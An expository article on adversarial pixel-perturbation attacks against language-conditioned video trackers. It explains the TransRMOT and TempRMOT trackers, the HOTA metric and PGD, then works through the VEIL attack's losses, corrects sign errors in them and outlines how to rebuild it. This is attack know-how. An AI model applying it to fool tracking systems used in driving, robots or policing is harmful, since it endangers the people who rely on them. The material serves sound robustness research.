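# Adversarial attacks on language-conditioned multi-object tracking

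## How a tracker follows a description, and how its input can be attacked

Referring multi-object tracking (RMOT) is a computer vision task in which a program receives a video and a short description in everyday language, such as "the left cars which are parked". The program must draw a box around every object that fits the description in each frame, and give each object an identity number that stays the same for as long as the object remains in view. Researchers call the description a referring expression, and an object it describes a referent. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the program's input, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the program follow the wrong object, lose the right one or confuse the identity numbers.

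*Referring Multi-Object Tracking* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task of referring multi-object tracking (RMOT), along with its first dataset and first tracker, TransRMOT. Earlier datasets for finding described objects in video mostly assumed that each description fits one object and holds for the whole clip. In RMOT, a description may fit anywhere from no objects to more than a hundred, and it may fit an object for only part of the clip. For example, "the cars which are turning" describes a car only while it is turning. A perfect box around a real car, which would be correct in ordinary multi-object tracking, is a mistake in RMOT if the description doesn't fit the car, so an attacker can cause errors without hiding anything from the tracker.

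Researchers mostly intend these trackers for driving, robots and surveillance. In *SEE NO EVIL*, Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque (2025) write that defence organisations already use RMOT at scale to follow people by clothing, hair colour or body size. They cite James O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article "How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans". The claim therefore has better support for police forces than for armies, and it is unclear whether the products in use resemble the research trackers described here.

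The example throughout is a street filmed by a camera on a moving car. On the left are two similar white cars, one parked at the kerb and one driving ahead at roughly the camera's speed. The expression is "the left cars which are parked", so only the car at the kerb is a referent. Colour and position do not distinguish the two cars, and their motion in the image is misleading, because the parked car sweeps across the picture as the camera passes while the moving car barely shifts. *Referring Multi-Object Tracking in Moving-Camera Videos via Global Motion Compensation* (Pai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows such a case.

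### From pixels and words to a referring score

*Referring Multi-Object Tracking with Diverse Dynamic Expressions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TempRMOT, a successor to TransRMOT. Both are transformers, neural networks whose central operation is attention. In attention, each vector in one set receives a weighted average of the vectors in another set, with larger weights for the vectors that match it better.

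Processing starts with two encoders. An image network (ResNet-50) turns the frame into grids of vectors at several scales, where each vector summarises one patch of the picture. A language network (RoBERTa), whose parameters stay fixed during training, turns the expression into one vector per word. The tracker then mixes the words into the picture. It computes a matrix $Q$ from the image vectors $I$, and matrices $K$ and $V$ from the word vectors, and forms

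$$\hat I = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\,V + I ,$$

where $d$ is the length of each vector (256 here). The product $QK^\top$ holds one number for each pair of image patch and word, and that number decides how much of the word goes into the patch. (Attention usually rescales these numbers so that they sum to one. The published formula leaves that step out.) A patch on either white car now carries traces of "left", "cars" and "parked". Further attention layers spread this information across the frame.

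The next stage, the decoder, works with object queries, which are vectors that each represent one candidate object. TransRMOT has 300 detect queries, which search every frame for objects that have just come into view, and one track query for each object it already follows. The first frame has only detect queries. If one of them detects the parked car, its updated vector becomes a track query in the second frame, where it locates the same car, is updated again and passes to the third frame. The identity number stays with the vector. No separate step compares boxes between frames, so anything that distorts the vector also puts the identity at risk.

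Three small output networks take each updated query as input. The class branch estimates whether the query represents a real object, the box branch gives the object's position and size, and the referring branch gives the referring score, a number between 0 and 1 for how well the object fits the expression. TransRMOT keeps queries with a class score above 0.7 and reports those whose referring score is also above 0.4. The moving car in the example therefore has its own query, box and track number throughout, and is left out of the output only because its referring score is low.

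Wu and colleagues tried several values for that cut-off. When they raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of true referent boxes that TransRMOT found fell from 39.22 to 27.47 per cent. About three in ten of the correct boxes found at 0.4 must therefore have scored between 0.4 and 0.6, close enough to the lower cut-off that a modest drop in score could remove them.

Accounts differ on where the words enter the tracker. Bouzidi and colleagues describe a decoder in which each query attends first to past queries, then to the frame and then, separately, to the words. The papers that introduced TransRMOT and TempRMOT add the words earlier, using the fusion formula above, so the decoder receives only the mixed features. *Tell Me What to Track* (Huang, Ni and colleagues, 2024) criticises this arrangement for guiding the decoder only indirectly. *HFF-Tracker* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues) also places the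 fusion between the image network and the encoder layers. The difference matters little to an attacker, because the attacks below only require the referring score to depend smoothly on the pixels, which it does on either account.

### What a memory of several frames adds

TransRMOT carries information from past frames to the current one in a single vector per object. The vector retains what a car looked like four frames ago only to the extent that later updates preserved it. This makes it a poor basis for judging words like "parked" or "turning", which describe change over time.

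TempRMOT stores the queries of several past frames in a track memory. The memory is first-in, first-out: when a new frame's queries go in, the oldest ones drop out. Zhang and colleagues set its length to four frames for Refer-KITTI, the dataset of Wu and colleagues. After the ordinary decoder has produced the current queries $Q_t$, a second attention stage compares them with the stored ones,

$$Q_t \leftarrow \text{CrossFrameAttn}\big(Q_t,\; Q_{t-\tau:t},\; Q_{t-\tau:t}\big),$$

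where $\tau$ is the length of the window and each stored vector carries a code for its age. The query for the parked car can thus draw directly on its own state one, two or three frames back. Another attention stage then lets the objects in the current frame exchange information, which helps with position relative to other objects. Finally a small network computes corrections to the box and the confidence.

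The memory does not check whether stored vectors are sound, so a bad one stays available until newer frames push it out. With a memory length of four, that takes four frames. Bouzidi and colleagues designed their attack, VEIL, partly to exploit this property, and it succeeded against both TransRMOT and TempRMOT.

### Scoring a track: IoU, DetA, AssA and HOTA

To say how much damage an attack does, one needs a score for tracking. The usual one is HOTA (Higher Order Tracking Accuracy), by Jonathon Luiten and colleagues. It starts from the overlap of a predicted box $A$ with a true box $B$, called intersection over union:

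$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)} .$$

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes an IoU of 0. For a chosen threshold $\alpha$, a predicted box is a true positive (TP) if it pairs up with a true box at an IoU of at least $\alpha$. A predicted box without a partner is a false positive (FP), and a true box without a partner is a false negative (FN). Detection accuracy is

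$$\text{DetA}_\alpha=\frac{|TP|}{|TP|+|FN|+|FP|} .$$

Association accuracy measures whether the numbers stay with the objects. Take one true positive $c$, which links a predicted number with a true object. Let $TPA(c)$ be the count of all true positives in the video that link the same number with the same object. Let $FNA(c)$ count the object's other appearances, where it has a different number or no box, and $FPA(c)$ the number's other boxes, which lie on something else. Then

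$$\text{AssA}_\alpha=\frac{1}{|TP|}\sum_{c\in TP}\frac{TPA(c)}{TPA(c)+FNA(c)+FPA(c)},\qquad \text{HOTA}_\alpha=\sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha\cdot\text{AssA}_\alpha}.$$

The final scores are averages over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and papers usually multiply them by 100. In RMOT, the ground-truth boxes include only objects that match the description, so a box around the moving car is a false positive however well it fits.

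The example now runs for ten frames. The parked car is visible in all of them, and the boxes are exact. The tracker is right for the first five frames, with the parked car under number 1, but makes an error in frame 6.

Suppose track 1 jumps to the moving car and stays there. The tracker then has five true positives, five false negatives (the parked car without a box) and five false positives (the boxes on the moving car), so DetA is 5/15, or 0.33. Number 1 is on the parked car in five frames, missing from it in five, and on the moving car in five, so AssA is also 5/15 and HOTA is 0.33. The table lists four other ways the tracker can fail.

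| What happens from frame 6 on | TP | FN | FP | DetA | AssA | HOTA | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 jumps to the moving car | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| The parked car drops out and the moving car appears under its own number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |
| The parked car is lost | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The parked car continues under a new number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
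| The parked car continues and the moving car joins the output | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0 |

Given how TransRMOT works, an attack on the referring scores alone would lead to the second row, where both cars keep their queries and numbers but swap scores. The first row requires the parked car's query to move onto the other car.

The last column counts identity switches, cases in which an object's number changes although the object is the same. Only one of the five failures raises this count. A tracker that leaves the described car to follow its neighbour adds no switches, so a low count under attack is reassuring only if HOTA and DetA also stay high. HOTA ranks the failures by how many boxes and links are wrong, so the score of 0.82 in the last row may greatly understate how much following the wrong car matters for a police officer or a robot.

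### Refer-KITTI and the trackers of 2025 and 2026

Most results in this field come from Refer-KITTI, which Wu and colleagues made from KITTI, a public set of driving videos. It has 818 expressions and 18 videos, 15 for training and three for testing. An expression fits 10.7 objects on average and holds for about half of its video. Labelling took little work because KITTI already gives every object a box and an identifying number. To label a turning car, for example, an annotator clicked on it in the frames where the turn began and ended, and software filled in the frames between.

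Refer-KITTI has only 215 distinct expressions and a vocabulary of 49 words, according to *YesTrack* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). To broaden the language, Zhang and colleagues built Refer-KITTI-V2, which has 21 videos and 9,758 expressions, 7,193 of them distinct. They used GPT-3.5 to write paraphrases and people to check them. *AerialMind*, by Chen, Liang and colleagues, extends the task to drone footage, with 93 videos and 24,600 expressions. *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track* (2026) extends it to networks of street cameras whose views hardly overlap, where a tracker must keep the same ID number for a car when it moves from one camera's view to another.

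The next table gives published HOTA scores, times 100, on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

| Tracker | Year | Refer-KITTI | Refer-KITTI-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRMOT | 2023 | 46.56 | 31.00 |
| TempRMOT | 2024 | 52.21 | 35.04 |
| DKGTrack | 2025 | 52.08 | 35.26 |
| HFF-Tracker | 2025 | 52.41 | – |
| COAL | 2026 | 53.38 | 43.46 |
| FlexHook | 2026 | 53.82 | 42.53 |
| YesTrack | 2026 | 54.00 | 43.75 |

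Small differences in this table mean little, and comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. When Wu and colleagues trained TransRMOT three times, its score varied by 0.71 either way, more than the gap between COAL and YesTrack on Refer-KITTI. YesTrack's two figures come from versions with different underlying trackers. Papers also disagree on the baseline. Wu and colleagues originally reported 35.54 for TransRMOT. Zhang and colleagues then found that predicted and true frames were misaligned in the benchmark, and they give 46.56 as the corrected score, but Pai and colleagues list 46.56 as the score before the correction and 38.06 as the score after it.

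TempRMOT's temporal memory stage raised its HOTA on Refer-KITTI-V2 from 31.00 to 34.46, and the box corrections brought it to 35.04. The memory mostly helps the tracker keep identities. On plain KITTI, without expressions, TempRMOT's AssA was 72.04 against 66.51 for TransRMOT, while its DetA was about a point lower.

The large recent gains are on the richer language of Refer-KITTI-V2, and two of the trackers behind them rely on big pretrained models of images and text. COAL, by Jia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *COAL*, uses one to propose boxes and write a caption for each object in advance. YesTrack first follows every object with an ordinary tracker and then shows a cropped image of each candidate to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small multimodal language model, along with the expression and an instruction to answer yes or no. It never lets the model write an answer. It reads off the model's internal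 values $\ell$ for the two words and computes

$$p=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}} ,$$

which does the job of a referring score. To save time, YesTrack can repeat this check only every fifth frame on Refer-KITTI and carry the result forward in between. Hu and colleagues concede that a wrong verdict may then persist until the next check. This is a short-term memory too, of a cruder kind than TempRMOT's.

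Choosing the right object remains hard even for these systems. When Hu and colleagues gave YesTrack perfect tracks, leaving it only to match words to objects, its HOTA rose to only 72.80 out of 100. Similar-looking objects cause a large part of the difficulty. Jia and colleagues argue that driving scenes are full of near-identical vehicles and that the training data cover few of the possible combinations of colour, place and action, so trackers learn to rely on the most obvious attribute and neglect the rest. Zhang and colleagues list confusion between similar colours or clothing among TempRMOT's failures. In *Language Decoupling with Fine-grained Knowledge Guidance for Referring Multi-object Tracking*, the DKGTrack paper, Li, Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a tracker that mistakes a white car moving on the left for a parked one.

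Motion words are a weak point even without an attack. Pai and colleagues tested iKUN, a 2024 system that tracks everything first and then selects by language. Its HOTA was 27.70 on expressions about moving objects and 45.87 on all others. When they estimated the camera's motion from the road surface and subtracted it, the score on moving objects rose to about 37. Only 21 of the 150 test expressions are about moving objects, so the weakness has little effect on the overall score. The two cars in the running example may therefore have similar referring scores before any attack.

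### Images and texts in one space

COAL compares two vectors directly to determine whether an object fits the description. It takes its basic features from CLIP, a pair of encoders that Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. Many of the models attacked and defended in this field contain CLIP or similar encoders.

CLIP has one network for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors of the same length. The measure of agreement between an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ is cosine similarity,

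$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Length plays no part. Training uses batches of $B$ images with their captions and lowers the loss

$$-\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\cos(u_i,v_j)/T)}$$

together with its mirror image, in which each caption has to find its picture. The constant $T$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near misses. The loss falls when an image moves towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. After enough batches, a photograph of a parked car lies near the words "a parked car", including in pictures and phrasings that never occurred in training.

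COAL builds one vector for each object, from the image, the caption and the box position, and one for the referring expression. It converts the cosine $S$ between an object's vector and the expression's into a matching probability, $(S+1)/2$. If the vectors had only two components, the expression might be $(1,0)$, the parked car $(0.8,0.6)$ and the moving car $(0.6,0.8)$. The cosines would be 0.8 for the parked car and 0.6 for the moving car, so the parked car would be the better match. Turning the moving car's vector a little more than 16 degrees toward the expression's would reverse that order. Real vectors have hundreds of components, which gives an attacker many more directions in which to change them.

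TransRMOT's referring branch is a learned linear layer whose input is the object query, which already includes information from the description. Because the branch does not compare image and text by cosine similarity, an attack on CLIP's cosine similarity does not work on TransRMOT without changes, although the general approach still applies.

### Perturbations and how to compute them

The change that an attacker adds to an image is a perturbation. Its size is limited by a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. If $x$ is the original frame and $x'$ the altered one, the condition is

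$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon .$$

Bouzidi and colleagues use $\epsilon=8/255$, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about three per cent of the full range. A value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. This limit applies to each value separately, and any number of values can change, so in practice nearly all of them do.

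To find a harmful perturbation within the budget, the attacker writes down a loss $\mathcal L$ that is large when the tracker errs in the desired way. In the example this could be $\mathcal L=s_{\text{moving}}-s_{\text{parked}}$, the moving car's referring score minus the parked car's. Training a network means computing how the loss changes with each parameter and adjusting the parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes how the loss changes with each pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the following step:

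$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\mathcal L\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal L$ holds one number per pixel value, positive if a brighter value would raise the loss and negative if a darker one would. The sign function throws away the size of that number and keeps the direction, so every value moves by the same small step $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then cuts back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or out of the valid range. (The name says "descent" although this version climbs. Climbing a loss and descending its negative are the same thing.)

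When each pixel value may change by at most $\eta$, the best small step uses only the sign of each gradient and ignores its size. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at pixel value $i$ and $d_i$ is the change to that value, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i d_i$. This sum is largest when each $d_i$ has size $\eta$ and the same sign as $g_i$, which makes the rise about $\eta\sum_i|g_i|$. A KITTI frame has roughly 1.4 million colour values, so the sum can be large even though each term is tiny. This is the main reason why changes that look like faint noise, or like nothing at all, can have a large effect on a score.

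Bouzidi and colleagues take 100 steps of $1/255$ each. A pixel value that always moves in one direction reaches its limit after eight steps. The attack runs longer because the gradient changes as the image does, and many values reverse direction along the way.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

PGD needs the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses this access, such as VEIL, is called a white-box attack. Such access is plausible because the code for TransRMOT and TempRMOT is public, and anyone who deploys a published model unchanged has in effect shared it with the attacker. A black-box attack works without the parameters. The attacker can send the system a great many slightly different images and infer from its outputs which changes help. Alternatively, the attacker can compute a perturbation on an available model and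 hope it also works on the one in use. Researchers call this transfer, and they also use the word when a perturbation keeps working after the user rewords the description. A white-box result alone is little evidence of either kind of transfer.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. For the two white cars, every row of the worked example would count as a success, and the loss could be the negative of the parked car's referring score. A targeted attack must produce one particular error, such as making the tracker present the moving car as the parked one. This is harder because the attacker has to lower one score past the cut-off and raise another. It is also often more harmful, because an operator is likely to notice an empty screen but has no reason to suspect a steady box around a plausible white car.

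In a digital attack, the attacker replaces the camera's frames with altered ones before they reach the tracker, which requires breaching the system or controlling a recording. Bouzidi and colleagues leave the user's words unchanged because they consider tampering with them impractical and easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues report that one pass of TempRMOT takes 144 milliseconds on their hardware. At that speed, the forward passes alone for 100 PGD steps take more than 14 seconds per frame, while KITTI records ten frames a second. An attacker can use this method on stored footage, but attacking a live camera would require much faster hardware, far fewer steps or a perturbation prepared in advance.

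## VEIL: how a perturbation against a referring tracker is computed

VEIL, the attack by Bouzidi and colleagues, alters only the pixels of a few video frames. It aims to give a high referring score to an object that doesn't fit the description, and to fill the tracker's memory with misleading vectors so that errors continue after the altered frames have passed. Each aim has its own loss, and VEIL uses PGD to maximize a weighted sum of the two. The formulas as printed don't produce a working attack, so anyone rebuilding VEIL has to supply a missing formula and correct at least one sign.

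### What the attacker knows and changes

VEIL is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs the tracker's parameters. The attacker also needs the user's expression, because the referring score depends on it, and must know which objects are the true referents, because the loss uses those labels. An attacker with a copy of the tracker could probably infer the referents from its output on the clean video.

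An attacker can disturb the match between words and objects by changing only pixels, leaving the user's words as typed. *Referring Multi-Object Tracking with Comprehensive Dynamic Expressions* (2024), the newest version of the TempRMOT paper, retains the formula that mixes the words into the picture. In that formula, $K$ and $V$ depend only on the words and stay constant during the attack, but $Q$ depends on the image. A changed pixel therefore affects the image vectors $I$ and also $Q$, which helps decide how much of each word a patch takes up. This lets the attacker make a patch on the moving car take up more of "parked". Pixels also suit PGD better than words do, because a pixel value can change by 1/255 and there is no equally small step from "parked" to another word.

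Bouzidi and colleagues also consider an attacker who disturbs the camera from a distance without touching the video file. Sound can shake the motion sensors that control image stabilisation, which blurs the picture, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt the camera's electronics, which adds patterned noise. PGD then adjusts the settings of a simulated disturbance instead of individual pixels. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) details these settings for FADE, a later attack on trackers that take no description. They are the strength and phase of the shaking, or the rows and widths of coloured stripes, so the attacker has far fewer numbers to choose than in a digital attack. VEIL's camera attacks are also simulated, and they require a model of the camera as well as of the tracker.

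The stated goal in every version is to end tracks and cause identity switches. This fits the memory part of VEIL better than the referring part, because swapping the two cars in the output of the earlier worked example added no identity switches.

### Choosing which wrong object to promote

Bouzidi and colleagues look for objects that could already be mistaken for the referent. Targeting these should take a smaller perturbation than a simpler attack that reverses all the labels, so that every referent counts as wrong and everything else as right. Four rules compare each candidate $j$ with a referent $i$ and give the candidate a label between 0 and 1.

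Similarity of the internal vectors comes first. If $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the final object queries, the label is

$$T^{\text{sem}}_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(q_i,q_j)>0.5 \text{ and } j \text{ is not a referent}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the two vectors need only point in roughly the same direction.

Closeness in the image matters because neighbouring objects share some of the same image features and surroundings. With $c_i$ and $c_j$ as the centres of the boxes, the rule is

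$$T^{\text{spa}}_j=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert_2+\varepsilon_0}\right).$$

The softmax turns the values into positive shares that sum to one, and the nearest object gets the largest share. The constant $\kappa$ controls how strongly the rule favours near objects, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The third rule ranks objects by uncertainty, computed as $1-|\sigma(\hat s_j)-0.5|$, where $\hat s_j$ is the raw output of the referring branch and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The $k$ objects with scores nearest 0.5 get the label 1, unless they are referents. The last rule averages the similarities between the boxes in size, position and aspect ratio.

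To apply the rules to the street scene, we add a cyclist on the far right and use invented numbers. The parked car has a referring score of 0.72, the moving car 0.35 and the cyclist 0.05. The parked car's vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the moving car's and 0.3 with the cyclist's. In units where the picture is 1 wide and 1 high, the parked car's centre is 0.16 from the moving car's and 0.65 from the cyclist's. The constants are $\kappa=0.2$ and $k=1$.

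| Label (invented example) | Moving car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Similar internal vector | 1 | 0 |
| Closeness in the image | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Score near 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Similar box | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Average of the four | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The moving car is the obvious choice under every rule, as it would be for a person trying to pick a plausible decoy.

Bouzidi and colleagues give no value for $\kappa$, which strongly affects the shares. With $\kappa=1$, the shares for closeness in the example become 0.99 and 0.01, but with distances in pixels, which run into the hundreds, the same constant would give the two objects nearly equal shares. The parked car must stay out of the softmax because its distance from itself is zero, which would give it the whole share. They also give no formulas for the three box similarities. The table uses ratios for area and aspect ratio, and one minus the distance,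 but this is only one option.

Another problem is that the rules for closeness and similar boxes don't exclude other referents. Expressions in Refer-KITTI often fit several objects, so the nearest lookalike of a parked car may well be another parked car that fits the same expression, and promoting it wouldn't help the attacker.

### The missing step from labels to a loss

The referring loss in the paper is a weighted sum of the four labels:

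$$\mathcal L_{\text{refer}}=w_{\text{sem}}T^{\text{sem}}+w_{\text{spa}}T^{\text{spa}}+w_{\text{conf}}T^{\text{conf}}+w_{\text{ctx}}T^{\text{ctx}} .$$

PGD can hardly have maximized this formula. The labels for similar vectors and uncertain scores are always 0 or 1. If a small change to the pixels raises a cosine from 0.80 to 0.81, the label stays at 1, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction. The other two labels vary smoothly, but they depend on the boxes, so increasing them would move or reshape boxes. The shares for closeness always sum to one, so adding them up over all objects would remove even their gradient. Nothing in the formula steadily rewards a higher referring score for the moving car, although raising that score is the whole purpose of the loss.

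Most likely the labels serve as false answers. The attacker would combine them into one target $y_j$ for each object, set the target of every true referent to 0, and then push the tracker's scores $p_j=\sigma(\hat s_j)$ towards the targets. A standard way to do this is to climb the negative of the cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{refer}}=\sum_j\Big[y_j\log p_j+(1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big].$$

This formula is a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper. Its slope with respect to the raw output $\hat s_j$ is $y_j-p_j$. For the invented scores, the slope is $0.88-0.35=0.53$ for the moving car, $0-0.72=-0.72$ for the parked car and $0.14-0.05=0.09$ for the cyclist. Gradient ascent would lower the parked car's score, raise the moving car's score and raise the cyclist's slightly.

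An attacker might instead reuse TempRMOT's training code for the referring score, which uses focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to cases the model already gets right. It is unclear whether VEIL computes the labels once per frame or again after every PGD step. If the labels change at every step, the attack can switch to a different decoy halfway through.

### Spoiling the memory

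The second loss mainly targets TempRMOT's track memory. TransRMOT has no track memory, and Bouzidi and colleagues list their attack on it as a referring attack only.

Let $H_{i,t}$ be the stored vector of object $i$ in frame $t$ of the memory, $N$ the number of objects and $\tau$ the number of stored frames. The continuity term is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{temporal}}=-\frac{1}{N(\tau-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=2}^{\tau}\lVert H_{i,t}-H_{i,t-1}\rVert_2 .$$

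The sum measures how much each object's vector changes from one frame to the next. The changes are normally small, because a parked car, for example, looks much the same a tenth of a second later. The attacker wants large changes, so that the tracker no longer matches the car to its earlier frames.

The similarity term compares different objects within the current frame:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distinct}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\big|\cos(q_i,q_j)\big| .$$

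If all the vectors become alike, the tracker can't match each history to its object. The absolute value is a slight flaw because it makes vectors that point in opposite directions count as perfectly similar, although a tracker could easily distinguish them.

Three more terms disturb other parts of the network:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{visual}}=-\operatorname{Var}(A)+\mathbb E[A]^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{linguistic}}=-\operatorname{mean}|\hat s|,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{box}}=\operatorname{Var}(b)+\lVert b-0.5\rVert .$$

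Here $A$ is the attention between the object queries and the image features, $\hat s$ is the referring output, and $b$ denotes the boxes, with coordinates given as fractions of the image size. The "linguistic" term is meant to disturb the separate attention step between queries and words. It is doubtful that this step exists, but an attacker can compute the term either way, since it uses only the referring output.

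An attack on the memory can outlast the altered frames, and a simple count shows for how long. Suppose the memory has eight slots, one of them for the current frame, and the attacker alters only frame 20. At frame 21 the memory holds frames 14 to 21, and at frame 27 it holds frames 20 to 27. At frame 28 the bad entry drops out. The tracker has by then consulted it in seven later frames, all of them clean. (If the eight slots hold only past frames, the count is eight.)

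The bad entry may do more or less harm than this. TempRMOT also passes each object's query on to the next frame, so part of the error can survive in newer vectors after the original entry is gone. But attention may give the bad entry little weight relative to the clean ones. Altering several frames in a row makes that less likely. Bouzidi and colleagues alter five frames for TempRMOT and two for TransRMOT, always starting after the tenth frame, when an eight-frame memory is already full of clean entries. After five altered frames, five of the eight entries are bad, and the newest will remain for seven more frames.

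However, a memory length of eight frames is strange for these experiments, because they use Refer-KITTI, where TempRMOT normally keeps four. *Referring Multi-Object Tracking with Comprehensive Dynamic Expressions* uses a length of eight only in a test on Refer-KITTI-V2 that, after training, lengthened the memory from five frames. With a four-frame memory, one altered frame would directly affect three later frames, and five altered frames in a row would replace the entire memory.

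### The combined loss and its signs

The five memory terms form a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{st}}=\alpha_T\mathcal L_{\text{temporal}}+\alpha_D\mathcal L_{\text{distinct}}+\alpha_V\mathcal L_{\text{visual}}+\alpha_L\mathcal L_{\text{linguistic}}+\alpha_B\mathcal L_{\text{box}},$$

and the complete objective gives the referring loss twice the weight of this sum:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=2\,\mathcal L_{\text{refer}}+1\,\mathcal L_{\text{st}}.$$

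The digital attack uses this total as the loss in the PGD update given earlier, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps of 1/255. Bouzidi and colleagues chose the weights 2 and 1 by experiment. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, weights of 20 and 10 would give the same attack. The ratio matters at pixels where the gradients of the two losses have opposite signs, since the larger weighted gradient then sets the direction of the update. How often that is the referring loss's gradient also depends on the five $\alpha$ weights, for which the paper gives no values.

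The plus sign in the update means that PGD increases the total loss, so each term should rise when the attack is working. The table compares the stated purpose of each memory term with the effect of increasing or decreasing it.

| Term | Stated purpose | Effect of climbing | Effect of descending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Make each object's vector jump between frames | Steadier vectors | Larger jumps |
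| Similarity | Make all objects' vectors alike | More similar vectors | More distinct vectors |
| Visual attention | Break the link between queries and picture | More even attention | More uneven attention |
| Referring output | Break the match with the words | Outputs closer to zero | Outputs further from zero |
| Boxes | Make the boxes unstable | Boxes spread out | Boxes pulled towards one central box |

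The continuity term has the wrong sign for this update. Larger jumps make it more negative, so increasing it shrinks the jumps and helps the tracker. Reversing the whole update doesn't fix this, because the similarity term would then push the objects' vectors apart, which also helps the tracker.

A small example shows how the two terms conflict. Let the parked car's vector in the previous frame be $(1,0)$ and the moving car's $(0,1)$. Without an attack, neither vector moves and the cosine between them is zero, so both terms equal 0. Suppose an attack succeeds perfectly and sends both vectors to $(-0.71,-0.71)$. The two cars are now indistinguishable, but each vector has jumped by 1.85. The similarity term rises to 1, while the continuity term falls to −1.85. With equal weights their sum is −0.85, so this ideal result scores lower than no attack under the objective that PGD maximizes. Longer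 vectors would lower the sum further, because the jump grows with their length and the cosine does not.

There are two ways to repair the formulas. One keeps the ascent and deletes the minus sign from the continuity term. The other switches to descent and puts a minus sign in front of the similarity term. Both have the same effect on these two terms but opposite effects on the other three. The first repair looks better because it spreads the boxes out, which fits the stated aim of instability, and weakens the referring outputs. Descent would push those outputs away from zero and could raise the tracker's confidence in outputs that are already correct.

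Even under the better repair, the term for the referring output may not have the expected effect. The rule for uncertain scores applies a sigmoid to $\hat s$, which suggests that $\hat s$ is a raw output and can be negative. If so, pushing $\hat s$ to zero moves every score to 0.5, above TempRMOT's cut-off of 0.4. In the street scene, the tracker would keep the parked car in its output and add the moving car. If $\hat s$ is instead the final score, the same term pushes all scores towards zero and the tracker loses both cars.

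### Rebuilding the attack

No later version of the paper settles these questions. Bouzidi and colleagues posted it on 2 September 2025 and last revised it the next day, and that revision has the formulas in this form. They also presented the work at *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Bouzidi and Al Faruque have a shorter NeurIPS abstract, which contains no formulas. VEIL appears to have no public code.

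FADE is the closest thing to a sequel to VEIL, and its formulas have a related problem. It also attacks continuity, through the cosine between an object's current and previous vectors. Bouzidi and colleagues write in the main paper that this cosine should fall, but their update maximises the loss, and the algorithm in the supplement to *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) also adds the gradient. FADE is easier to correct than VEIL because all of its loss terms should fall, so changing the plus in the update to a minus fixes them all. This may mean that the group thinks of its losses as quantities to minimise. If so, VEIL's continuity term was right, and the error is in its update and similarity term. The FADE formulas don't show what the VEIL code did.

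Both trackers performed so badly under attack that the code probably differs from the printed formulas. But that damage is weak evidence for any particular term. The referring loss has twice the weight and could have caused much of the damage, even against TempRMOT. The claim that VEIL works by corrupting the memory would be more convincing if each memory term were tested on its own.

Someone rebuilding VEIL should choose the sign of each term to match its stated purpose, then check on a few frames that the jumps between stored vectors grow. They also need to choose and publish the referring loss, the weights within each part, the constants $\kappa$ and $k$, and the memory length. If these choices aren't published, any of them could explain a failed replication. A sign error would be most misleading in a test of a defence, because a continuity term with the wrong sign steadies the tracker's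 memory and would make almost any defence look effective.

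## VEIL: what it did to two referring trackers

Bouzidi and colleagues tested VEIL on TransRMOT and TempRMOT with videos and expressions from Refer-KITTI. Altering pixels in two frames (0.2 seconds at KITTI's ten frames a second) lowered TransRMOT's HOTA from 69.66 to 56.26, and altering five frames (0.5 seconds) lowered TempRMOT's from 68.70 to 49.89. The damage is large for such short attacks, but its cause is less clear because the experiments leave out the comparisons that would separate the effects of VEIL's two losses from each other and from the effect of ordinary noise.

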